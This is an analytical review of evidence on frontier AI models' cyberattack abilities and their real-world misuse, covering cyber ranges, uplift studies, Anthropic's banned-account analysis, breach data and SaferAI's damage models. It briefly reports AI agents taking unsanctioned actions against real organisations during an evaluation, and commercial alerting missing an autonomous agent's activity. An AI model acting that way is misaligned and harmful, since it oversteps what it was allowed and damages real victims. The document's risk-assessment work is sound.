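The models attacking Zero Energy also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. But allowing internet access carries risks. In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single evaluation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute could resume most of its evaluations, with tighter controls on internet access. These controls are sensible, but they may make it harder to measure what a model could do without them.

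Whether a range score is too high or too low depends a lot on the victim. A small firm's unmonitored network is fairly similar to The Last Ones, so for an attacker who is already inside, the test's limits on budget and tuning may well matter more than its lack of defenders. The lack of defenders probably matters most when the victim is a bank with a security team on duty all night. AISI made a similar distinction in April, concluding that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. AISI could not be sure about well-defended ones.

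### Tests on working systems

AISI has also used models to attack a staging copy of its own research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise. The copy held no real data but had the same defences as the live version. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see.

The models found several serious flaws that nobody had planted or noticed. One route to other users' data took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. Finding such flaws is better evidence of real-world ability than a score on a planted route, although it covers only one organisation and again assumes an attacker who is already inside.

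In the same exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one correctly flagged some of its more aggressive behaviour. An organisation's chance of noticing an AI attacker may therefore depend heavily on which alerting product it uses. The published results cover only the alerts, and someone would still have to act on them to stop an attack.

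When the models only read the platform's source code, they produced the most reports of serious flaws and the most false alarms. Many of the reported flaws were minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting them required AISI's most experienced engineers. Attackers would face the same problem, though they could have the model try each flaw to see which ones worked, at the risk of setting off alerts.

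The UK government has also tried using the same abilities for defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a 2026 case study from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month of hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations used models to search the government's public code for weaknesses. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting the time of the people who checked them. The organisations already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections against them. They fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

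This is good evidence that the models help defenders. It is weaker evidence that they help attackers, because finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. However, the code was public, so an attacker could have searched it with the same models. The case study also reports that many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well when teams set them up properly. At least for scanning code, how people use a model may matter more than the newest model's score.

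### People working with a model

Most of these tests measure what a model does alone, not uplift. *CyberSecEval 3*, by Wan and colleagues, reports an early uplift study that Meta ran in 2024. Sixty-two employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted a simulated hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different challenge using both the internet and Meta's Llama 3 model. Neither the experts nor the novices improved significantly with the model.

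The study couldn't separate the model's effect from the effects of practice or of differences between the two challenges, because everyone had the model the second time. The study was also small, and its result is now mostly of historical interest because Llama 3 was far weaker than models that can finish a whole range unaided.

The newer models can do most of the practical work in a network attack, whereas a novice in biology still has to do the laboratory work. Someone who could never complete Zero Energy alone would presumably complete it nearly every time if they had GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards and could set up the software that lets the model act. Their uplift would be almost as large as the model's own success rate. An expert who could finish the range anyway would mainly save time and money.

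AISI's exercise on its own platform included a security researcher who steered a model and approved each of its actions. The researcher and the autonomous agent both found the most important flaw. But nobody attempted the same task without a model, so the exercise can't show how much the model added to the researcher's own skill.

### Whether attackers would use it

In early 2025, before any of the range results, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at the technology company Cisco, argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that the field was measuring too little of the chain from capability to harm. They point out that a risk assessment needs to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. Testing a model's capability covers the hazard and part of the frequency. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the model, which they are more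 likely to do if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write such messages well, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, but they acknowledge that attackers might also have been slow to adopt the models.

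In a case of their own, Lukošiūtė and Swanda then wrote 100 neutrally phrased technical questions that an attacker might ask an assistant and put them to three leading models of the time. The models complied at least 90% of the time, and between 33% and 55% of their answers were correct. On openly malicious requests from an existing benchmark, the same models had complied only 8% to 34% of the time, so tests that use such requests can make refusals look far more protective than they are. The researchers still rated the risk as only moderate, because the help sped up known techniques and did not let complete novices carry out an attack from start to finish.

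That rating is now out of date. In AISI's tests, models now complete whole simulated attacks without human help, and the cost of about $168 per success is directly relevant to two of the adoption factors, lower costs and more victims at once. By reporting costs, AISI also partly follows the paper's recommendation that evaluators include economic measures. There is still little public evidence on avoiding detection. A range cannot show who will adopt a model or what damage they will do, so the paper's central criticism applies to Zero Energy almost as much as it did to the 2025 tests.

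Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should track many of them as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must still set priorities. Events in 2026 give the objection some support. AISI reported the first completed range in April, and the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The ranges therefore gave reasonable warning that attackers would start using AI agents. However, the NCSC adds that those attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the attacks seen so far do not match Zero Energy's most striking result, that models can find their own way through a hardened network.

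Evidence of damage takes even longer to appear. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November, software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

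## Which stages of a cyberattack are costly, and where attackers use AI

Completing a cyber range shows that a model can carry out a whole simulated attack, but not which stages of a real attack used to hold people back or which ones they now use AI for. Two AI companies have published evidence on these questions. Google DeepMind asked experts what each stage of past attacks would cost to repeat, and Anthropic examined what hundreds of banned users had asked its models to do. The two sources mostly agree on where AI is useful to attackers, but neither can show how much additional damage AI has caused.

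### What each stage costs

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into seven stages, following an established model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious software or other tools (weaponization), gets them to the target (delivery) and uses a flaw to make them run (exploitation). The attacker then secures lasting access (installation), directs the compromised machines from outside (command and control), and steals, spies or destroys (actions on objectives).

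The DeepMind researchers used records of past incidents and more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to decide which attacks to study. Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued these attempts, mainly by watching how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Google's Gemini models. The researchers chose seven typical attacks: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two common attacks on websites, and attacks that exploit unreported flaws.

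The seven attacks were chosen because they were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. Because of the last criterion, the average saving from AI across the seven would probably overstate the saving for cybercrime in general. The 12,000 attempts show what people tried to do with AI, but not whether they succeeded.

Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated the cost of repeating 13 of the most damaging attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Each expert took two attacks and estimated, for every stage, the days of work and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI. The researchers converted the work into money using a salary of $500,000, and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounts for at least 10% of the total cost.

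| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |

The 10% mark for a bottleneck is fairly low. If all seven stages cost the same, each would take about 14% of the total, so a stage can be cheaper than average and still count as a bottleneck. Weaponization, the stage where attackers prepare their tools, has by far the largest share of cost. In dollars, the final stage is the most expensive, at $525,000 on average against about $207,000 for weaponization. But with only 13 attacks, one unusual case can reverse the ranking, and the final stage's average falls to $16,500 without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign.

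Cost is also only part of what makes a stage hard. All 13 attacks got far enough to become famous, so the estimates show where successful attackers spend their resources but leave out the stages at which other attacks fail. Delivery accounts for 8% of the cost on average, but if most attempts fail at that stage, it limits harm far more than its share of the cost suggests.

The choice of a well-paid Google expert matters too. A novice may be unable to build the tools however much they spend, and a share of cost doesn't show whether a model would make it possible. For a criminal who earns less than the expert, labour is a smaller part of the budget relative to servers and other purchases, so a model that saves labour would save that person proportionally less.

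### How much a model could save

Rodriguez and colleagues want to track AI's effect on attackers roughly as statisticians track inflation. They would keep a basket of typical attacks, updated as attackers' habits change, and measure how much easier a given model makes each stage. The measurements would include how long a task takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill the user needs and how easily the user can repeat it against other targets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise advises companies to look for bottlenecks in cyber operations where AI could meaningfully help attackers.

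The most a model can save by helping with one stage is that stage's share of the total cost. Halving the cost of weaponization would make the average attack 18% cheaper. Making weaponization free would make the attack 36% cheaper, so the same budget would pay for a little over one and a half times as many attacks. Making installation free would save only 3%. Large savings therefore require a model that helps with several stages.

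Cheaper attacks lead to more attacks only if cost was holding attackers back, and the phishing figures for 2023 suggest that it isn't always.

The framework's published tests measured success at separate challenges, not how much money an attacker would save. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection, 30% at developing malware, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting flaws. It could issue only 30 commands per challenge, so the test may have understated its ability. The DeepMind researchers concluded that the models of the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not enable breakthroughs.

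That result is now out of date. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in November 2025, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded. The score shows that the model could do almost all of these tasks at least once, but not how reliably it could do them. An unreliable tool saves an attacker less effort.

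Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 new challenges that required several stages in succession, and it completed none. This was good evidence that a model able to complete single stages could not yet carry out a whole attack, and Google cited it when concluding that the model was below Google's capability threshold. By the following April, however, another company's model had completed a whole simulated attack.

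### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups hundreds of techniques under 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing data.

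Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used AI to develop tools, nearly always malicious software. About 84% used it to help avoid detection. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a breached network.

This pattern fits the DeepMind estimates fairly well, because the most expensive stage is also the one where most of these accounts used AI. Attackers may use AI where it saves them the most work, but the pattern could also come from the tools they used. Language models are particularly good at writing code, and 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. People who use a programming tool will tend to ask for programs whether or not programming is their biggest expense.

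The 6.5% figure is also easy to misread because it is a share of all 832 accounts, including those whose users never broke into a network and so had no chance to move around inside one. If only 10% of them had broken in, the 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement would be about two-thirds of those that could have. Without knowing how many succeeded, we can't tell whether attackers rarely want this kind of help or rarely get far enough to need it.

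Attackers' use of AI shifted somewhat towards the later stages of an attack, but the overall pattern stayed much the same. From the first six months to the second, searching for user accounts inside a victim's systems became 8.9% more common and automated theft of data 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

### A score built by adding

The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half-year to 56% in the second.

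The rating comes from a score out of 100. Up to 35 points are for threat, which covers intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. Another 35 are for vulnerability, which here means how much the model could help with the request and how far the product lets the user automate it. The remaining 30 are for actual or potential impact. Claude grades the user's technical skill, and Anthropic's automated classifiers and human investigators contribute to other parts.

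Security specialists traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to catch worrying cases even when one is absent or unclear. A curious user with no malicious intent who ends up with a dangerous program could in principle score up to 65 this way, whereas multiplying would give zero. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it means the score is not a probability of harm, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

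A rise from 33% to 56% may reflect a fairly small change in the scores themselves. Most accounts were rated low in the first half-year and medium in the second, so the cut-off between the two ratings lies near the middle of the range, where a slight shift in scores moves many accounts across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average increase of about six points would produce the rise.

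The score also depends on the model, so the same person making the same requests would presumably score higher with a more capable version of Claude. That would be a real increase in the help available to attackers, but it wouldn't mean that more dangerous people had arrived or that existing attackers' goals had changed.

Claude grades the skill of its own users, but this grade seems to have little effect on how accounts rank. When Guru and colleagues removed it from the score, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the old one. This check can't reveal mistakes in the other parts of the score, some of which also come from Anthropic's automated systems.

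### Why counting techniques fell short

The number of techniques an attacker uses, which investigators have traditionally treated as a sign of a serious attacker, correlated only weakly with the risk score among the banned accounts (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A model can supply techniques that its user never learned, and Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques, compared with about 20 for the most skilled.

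The most dangerous case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around Claude Code that let it carry out many stages in succession and choose its next step from what it found. People set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data, but they no longer had to connect one stage to the next themselves. This reduction in human work can be easy to miss in a table that lists costs for each stage separately.

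One case is enough to show that the number of techniques an attacker uses can be a very poor measure of how dangerous they are, but it is much weaker evidence that orchestration generally marks out dangerous attackers. That idea is plausible, but it rests mostly on an explanation found after the fact for one extreme case. MITRE's catalogue has no category for orchestration, so the analysis doesn't count how many of the other accounts did something similar, or how many of those caused little harm.

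Lateral movement was the best single marker Guru and colleagues could count. The 54 accounts that used AI for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that difference is probably built in, because the score includes points for impact, and someone already moving through a victim's network can do more damage than someone still writing a program.

### Real victims, in hours

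Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which also contains the five biology cases, describes cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026. These accounts cover later stages of misuse than the June analysis because they include what happened to the targets.

Several operations took only hours or days. In one, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations' systems in about 34 hours. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days in an unsuccessful attempt to access an unreleased Claude model.

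Other cases stand out because a few people could attack many organisations. One French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50.

These cases show that attackers using AI have completed whole attacks on working networks with real defenders and real data, which no cyber range can show. They did it without Anthropic's strongest models, since the company found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable. But the cases, including the hacktivist's success rate of one in three, are poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because Anthropic selected these operations for being notable and says they aren't typical misuse.

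The size of the uplift is also uncertain. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is believable, especially where one person handled dozens of victims, but it is an expert judgement, not a comparison with the same people working without AI. The attackers used familiar methods throughout. If they would have attacked some of the same organisations without AI, only the additional victims and the time saved count as uplift.

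More autonomous attacks did not always do more harm, and a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. According to Anthropic, autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but many other factors determine how severe it is. That qualifies the June finding about orchestration. An attacker who automates the whole chain can reach more victims, but the damage to each one depends heavily on who the attacker targets and how they use the access.

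### Who is missing from the records

Both companies' records come from their own services, so they leave out attackers who use no AI and those who run an open-weight model on their own machines. The records therefore can't show what share of all cyberattacks involves AI, or whether attackers who use AI succeed more often than those who don't.

Anthropic could ban only the attackers it detected using Claude. Careful attackers are presumably harder to detect, so careless ones are probably overrepresented among the 832 banned accounts. The typical attacker who uses Claude may therefore be more capable than these accounts make them look.

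Guru and colleagues then kept only the accounts with enough detail to classify, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. Somebody who asked for one malicious script and left would be less likely to be included than somebody who worked with Claude for weeks. The median of 16 techniques per account is therefore probably too high for misuse in general. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

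Selection can also produce a trend. Suppose equal numbers of low-risk and riskier accounts are active throughout the year, and Anthropic always catches 40% of the low-risk ones. If it catches 20% of the riskier accounts in the first half-year, they make up 33% of the bans. If its methods then improve and it catches 51% of them in the second half, they make up 56%. This would produce the full reported increase without any change in users' behaviour.

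Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. It could explain all of it only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. That would be a big improvement for half a year, so some of the increase is probably real. The shift towards activity inside victims' networks supports this only weakly, because better detection of live attacks could also produce it.

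A rising share doesn't show that the number of attackers is growing, either. Guru and colleagues say the number is growing, but bans could also increase because there are more investigators or because more people use Claude.

### Breaches and losses

Records of attacks collected from victims avoid some of these problems, because they include attackers who used no AI. The best-known is the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents, according to TeckNexus' *Verizon’s 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*.

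Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. Software flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon links the change to AI, which it says has helped attackers cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

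Slower repairs are another possible explanation. The security company Tenable, which contributed data to the study, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* that organisations faced many more flaws needing urgent attention than the year before. The median time they took to fix them also rose, from 32 days the year before. When flaws stay open longer, attackers have more opportunities to exploit them, even if they work no faster. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the 31% figure doesn't show how much each contributes.

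A share can also rise without any increase in the number of attacks behind it. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 breaches begin with software flaws, and that better login security then prevents 200 of the others. The same 250 breaches would now make up 31% of the remaining 800, up from 25%. Comparisons between years are also approximate, because Verizon pools data from many contributors, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) explains.

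Particle.news' *Verizon’s 2026 DBIR Finds Software Flaw Exploits Now Lead Most Breaches* summarises Verizon's view that AI mostly automates and scales up known techniques. Anthropic has reached much the same conclusion, but it also gave Verizon 11 months of the data behind Anthropic's analysis of banned accounts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Timing is a bigger limitation, because Verizon's data cover only November 2024 to October 2025. That period includes most or all of the half-year in which Anthropic rated a third of its banned accounts medium risk or higher, but little of the half-year in which it rated more than half of them that way. It also ended before any of the operations in Anthropic's September report and before any model had completed one of AISI's ranges.

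None of this shows a change in total harm. Verizon's published summary describes how breaches begin, not how much money victims lost. TeckNexus reports that ransomware remained pervasive while ransom payments declined, which is mild evidence against a surge in losses during that period. But ransom payments are a poor measure of damage, because a victim who refuses to pay can still lose data and weeks of work. The British cybersecurity agency more recently warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but its warning is about the number of attacks, not their cost.

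Even complete figures for 2026 might not settle the question quickly. If AI-assisted attacks caused 5% of all losses, and those losses doubled while everything else stayed the same, total losses would rise by only 5%. One unusually destructive attack, or a one-year drop in ransomware, could easily hide a change of that size.

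## SaferAI's models from benchmark score to expected cyber damage

Researchers can't yet tell from records of real attacks how much damage AI has added, so some have tried to estimate it by putting a number on every stage and multiplying. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed public attempt in December 2025. Its risk models convert an AI model's scores on hacking tests into an estimate of yearly damage in dollars. Adam Swanda, one of the co-authors, had argued earlier that year that such tests capture too little of the chain from capability to harm.

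The method, which Murray and colleagues set out in full, has six steps. The researchers choose attack scenarios, split each one into factors, estimate those factors for a world without useful AI, and pick indicators of an AI model's ability. They then ask experts how a given level of ability would change each factor, and combine the answers by simulation. The factors fit into one formula:

expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

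### One ransomware scenario in four numbers

The researchers combined attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 possible scenarios. They kept nine, favouring attacks that were realistic, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI. The nine range from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a state stealing missile designs.

In one of SaferAI's models, groups of about ten criminals attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. They lock the victim's files, threaten to publish stolen data and demand a ransom. The table uses the baseline estimates from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which assume that AI gives attackers no real help.

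| Factor | Central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | Repeated fractions of an assumed 700 criminal affiliates |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | Staff time and records of past attacks |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Nine uncertain steps, each 50% to 90% likely |
| Average ransom per success | $30,000 | A $100,000 ransom, paid 30% of the time |

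Multiplying these numbers gives about 128 successful attacks and $3.8 million in ransoms a year. The risk model also counts what victims spend on recovery, so its figure for total damage is higher.

The estimate of ten groups rests on thin data. The researchers began with affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assumed there were 700, partly from the known size of one gang, LockBit, and that about 200 of these were groups of ten. They then assumed that 40% of the groups attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both locked files and stole data, and that 29% of the remainder got in through a software flaw, which left about ten groups. But according to other sources they cite, 83% to 96% of ransomware cases involved data theft, though some of those cases may not have involved locked files. If 90% of the groups both locked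 files and stole data, there would be about 21 groups, and the estimated damage would roughly double.

The estimate of 200 attempts is a compromise between the roughly 150 a year that the researchers thought a group would have time for and the 350 that records of past attacks seemed to imply. The 350 assumes three or four successes a year for each person in the group and one success in every ten attempts. But most of those records count successes per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole group. If every affiliate were a group of ten, the same calculation would give about 35 attempts a year, well below the researchers' plausible range of 75 to 500.

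A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether this review would catch mistakes, the researchers sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test involved one reviewer and covered only probabilities, while the least reliable estimates in the ransomware scenario are the counts of groups and attempts.

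### From a test score to a changed factor

The researchers considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks as indicators of an AI model's ability and chose Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and matched each factor to whichever benchmark seemed more relevant.

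No data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware groups, so the researchers used structured expert elicitation, a way of collecting expert guesses that tries to limit common errors such as overconfidence. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine took part. For each factor, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagined that attackers had an AI model that could reliably do that task and everything easier, and estimated what the factor would be. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Then they discussed their answers in a session led by superforecasters and privately answered again.

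The ransomware scenario had ten factors to estimate, so each expert had to answer 50 such questions per round. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the work, estimating one scenario this way takes eight weeks and costs $10,000.

In the discussion, some experts expected AI to bring in few new groups because the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. LockBit, for example, had asked its affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without a gang, at least in countries with weak policing, though a group with no reputation may struggle to make a credible threat. Experts agreed that AI could save a lot of technical work, but a group might not want to attack more often because that would attract attention. Many found it hard to infer from a hacking test whether AI would help anyone negotiate a ransom.

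The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Part of the reason is that a probability of 60% can only rise to 100%, while the number of groups has no upper limit. Even perfect success at all nine uncertain steps would multiply the number of successful attacks by only about 16. A much larger increase in damage would have to come from more groups, more attempts or more damage per attack, which are the quantities the experts disagreed about most.

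Some experts were probably overconfident too. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

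### Combining uncertain estimates

The ransomware scenario would have one successful attack about every 12 years if all eleven baseline estimates were at the low end of their ranges, and about 8,500 a year if all were at the high end. Neither figure is very useful, because eleven separate estimates are very unlikely to all be wrong by that much in the same direction.

Monte Carlo simulation estimates how likely different totals are. A computer picks a random value for each factor, choosing values near the expert's best guess more often than extreme ones, then multiplies them to get one possible total. Repeating this many times shows the average damage and how often the damage exceeds any given amount. If the estimates err independently, a rough calculation puts 90% of the results for successful attacks within about a hundredfold range. That is still very wide, but much narrower than the factor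 of about 100,000 between the two extremes.

In each round, the computer takes all its values from a single expert. An expert who expects AI to attract many new groups may also expect those groups to succeed more often, and mixing answers from different experts would lose that connection.

The simulation can't account for uncertainty that the experts left out. If all nine overlooked the same obstacle, the range of results would be too narrow however many rounds the simulation ran. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they asked about uncertainty in the average damage, not about rare extreme attacks. Where a few huge attacks cause most of the damage, the method probably understates the risk.

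### Nine scenarios, mostly with simulated experts

The researchers had the resources to ask human experts about only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions in five roles, such as a malware specialist and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

With the AI available in October 2025, estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase. Estimated damage was even higher at a hypothetical level where AI could do every task in both benchmarks.

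The researchers had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, which makes seven out of nine less striking. The phishing result is also hard to reconcile with the fact that phishing reports did not rise notably in 2023, although AI models had improved a lot by late 2025.

The two scenarios where damage fell were ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That may be true, but part of the fall is probably an artefact. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average without changing the best guess. The risk models calculate the average of a quantity as

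(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline best guess is 10 groups, with limits of 1 and 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert also answers 10 but sets limits of 8 and 12, the average drops to 10. The same shrinkage in all four factors would cut the estimated damage by about 70%, even though every best guess stayed the same. The researchers saw this effect in several other scenarios, so some of the reported increases are probably too small.

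None of the four factors was the main cause of the change across the nine scenarios, and attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The researchers gave each factor credit in proportion to the logarithm of its change. For example, if AI doubled the number of groups and tripled their chance of success, damage would rise sixfold, and the two factors would get 39% and 61% of the credit. A factor can get most of the credit even when the total increase is too small to matter. Since one AI model supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, this finding is weak evidence about real attackers.

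Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and at most 15%. For quantities, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. If their estimates for the number of groups, the attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, their total would be less than 3% of the human one. In practice, the human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The comparison can't show which group was right, but the researchers think the simulated results may all be too low.

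In the human estimates, AI also changed which steps were most likely to stop an attack. Without AI, gaining higher access rights was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines, but with the AI of late 2025 the order reversed. It would be a mistake to redirect a security budget on this basis. The central baseline estimates give attackers a 70% chance of gaining higher access rights and a 65% chance of moving between machines, which would make moving between machines the bigger obstacle even without AI. The reported order therefore presumably depends on how the simulation averages the ranges around these estimates.

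The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to deal with first. Even that seems optimistic for comparisons between scenarios. Taking the espionage result at face value would mean giving defence against states a lower priority, but the result may largely reflect how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

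### Old scores, fixed defences and missing attacks

The "current" level of AI in these risk models, which assumes a model that solves about half of Cybench and one in eight BountyBench tasks, is now well out of date. If the length of hacking tasks that the best models can do kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026. The hypothetical level where AI can do every task is probably a better guide to the present, at least for Cybench, since by April a model was solving most expert-level puzzles of the same kind.

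Two models with full marks on both benchmarks would get the same damage estimate even if only one of them could take over a hardened network. SaferAI is working to add other indicators, including cyber range results and records of real incidents.

Even when a benchmark is still hard, its scores can be difficult to convert into a level of ability. The best BountyBench system in the study had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The researchers added up those ranks and treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, but it had found two of those 14 and three much harder ones. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of an AI model with quite different abilities from the one tested.

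The risk models assume that safeguards don't limit attackers' access to an AI model's abilities, and that defences stay as they are. Both assumptions tend to make the damage estimates too high. The researchers reply that determined attackers can get round most current safeguards, and that a factor for access would be easy to add. They also expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true of small companies, but UK government teams have used AI to find and fix flaws in their own code, which suggests that some defenders are moving quickly too.

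Other simplifications make the estimates too low. A new kind of attack has a baseline of zero, so its estimated risk is zero whatever the multiplier. Murray and colleagues argue that new kinds of attack were probably a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, which no person had planned, fits none of the nine scenarios. The scenarios are also too narrow to add up to a figure for all cybercrime.

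The factors also affect one another. More groups will probably attempt an attack if it becomes more likely to work. Suppose it is equally likely that 5 groups each have a 5% chance of success or that 15 groups each have a 15% chance, and each group tries once. Multiplying the averages, 10 groups and 10%, gives one success, but the correct average is 1.25. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they mostly treat the factors as independent. To model the connections, they would need experts to estimate how strong each one is, and poor estimates might introduce more error than leaving the connections out.

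### Whether to ask for the total directly

Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's summary, questioned the whole approach and suggested showing cybersecurity experts a new AI model and asking them directly how much damage they expect it to cause. The experts can then allow for things the formula leaves out. For example, attacks may multiply if they become very profitable, companies may spend more on defence as their losses grow, and governments may step in if the damage gets bad enough.

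SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. They cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a question into parts improved estimates, but accepted that those results may not carry over to AI. They also want to know where the risk comes from, which a single total can't show.

The researchers added that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Fabien thought this was a bad reason to prefer them, because experts who agree on the pieces but not the total must disagree about how the pieces fit together, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. The researchers answered that experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. They conceded that their fixed picture of attackers and defenders is probably the method's biggest drawback. They hope to try both approaches and use one to check the other.

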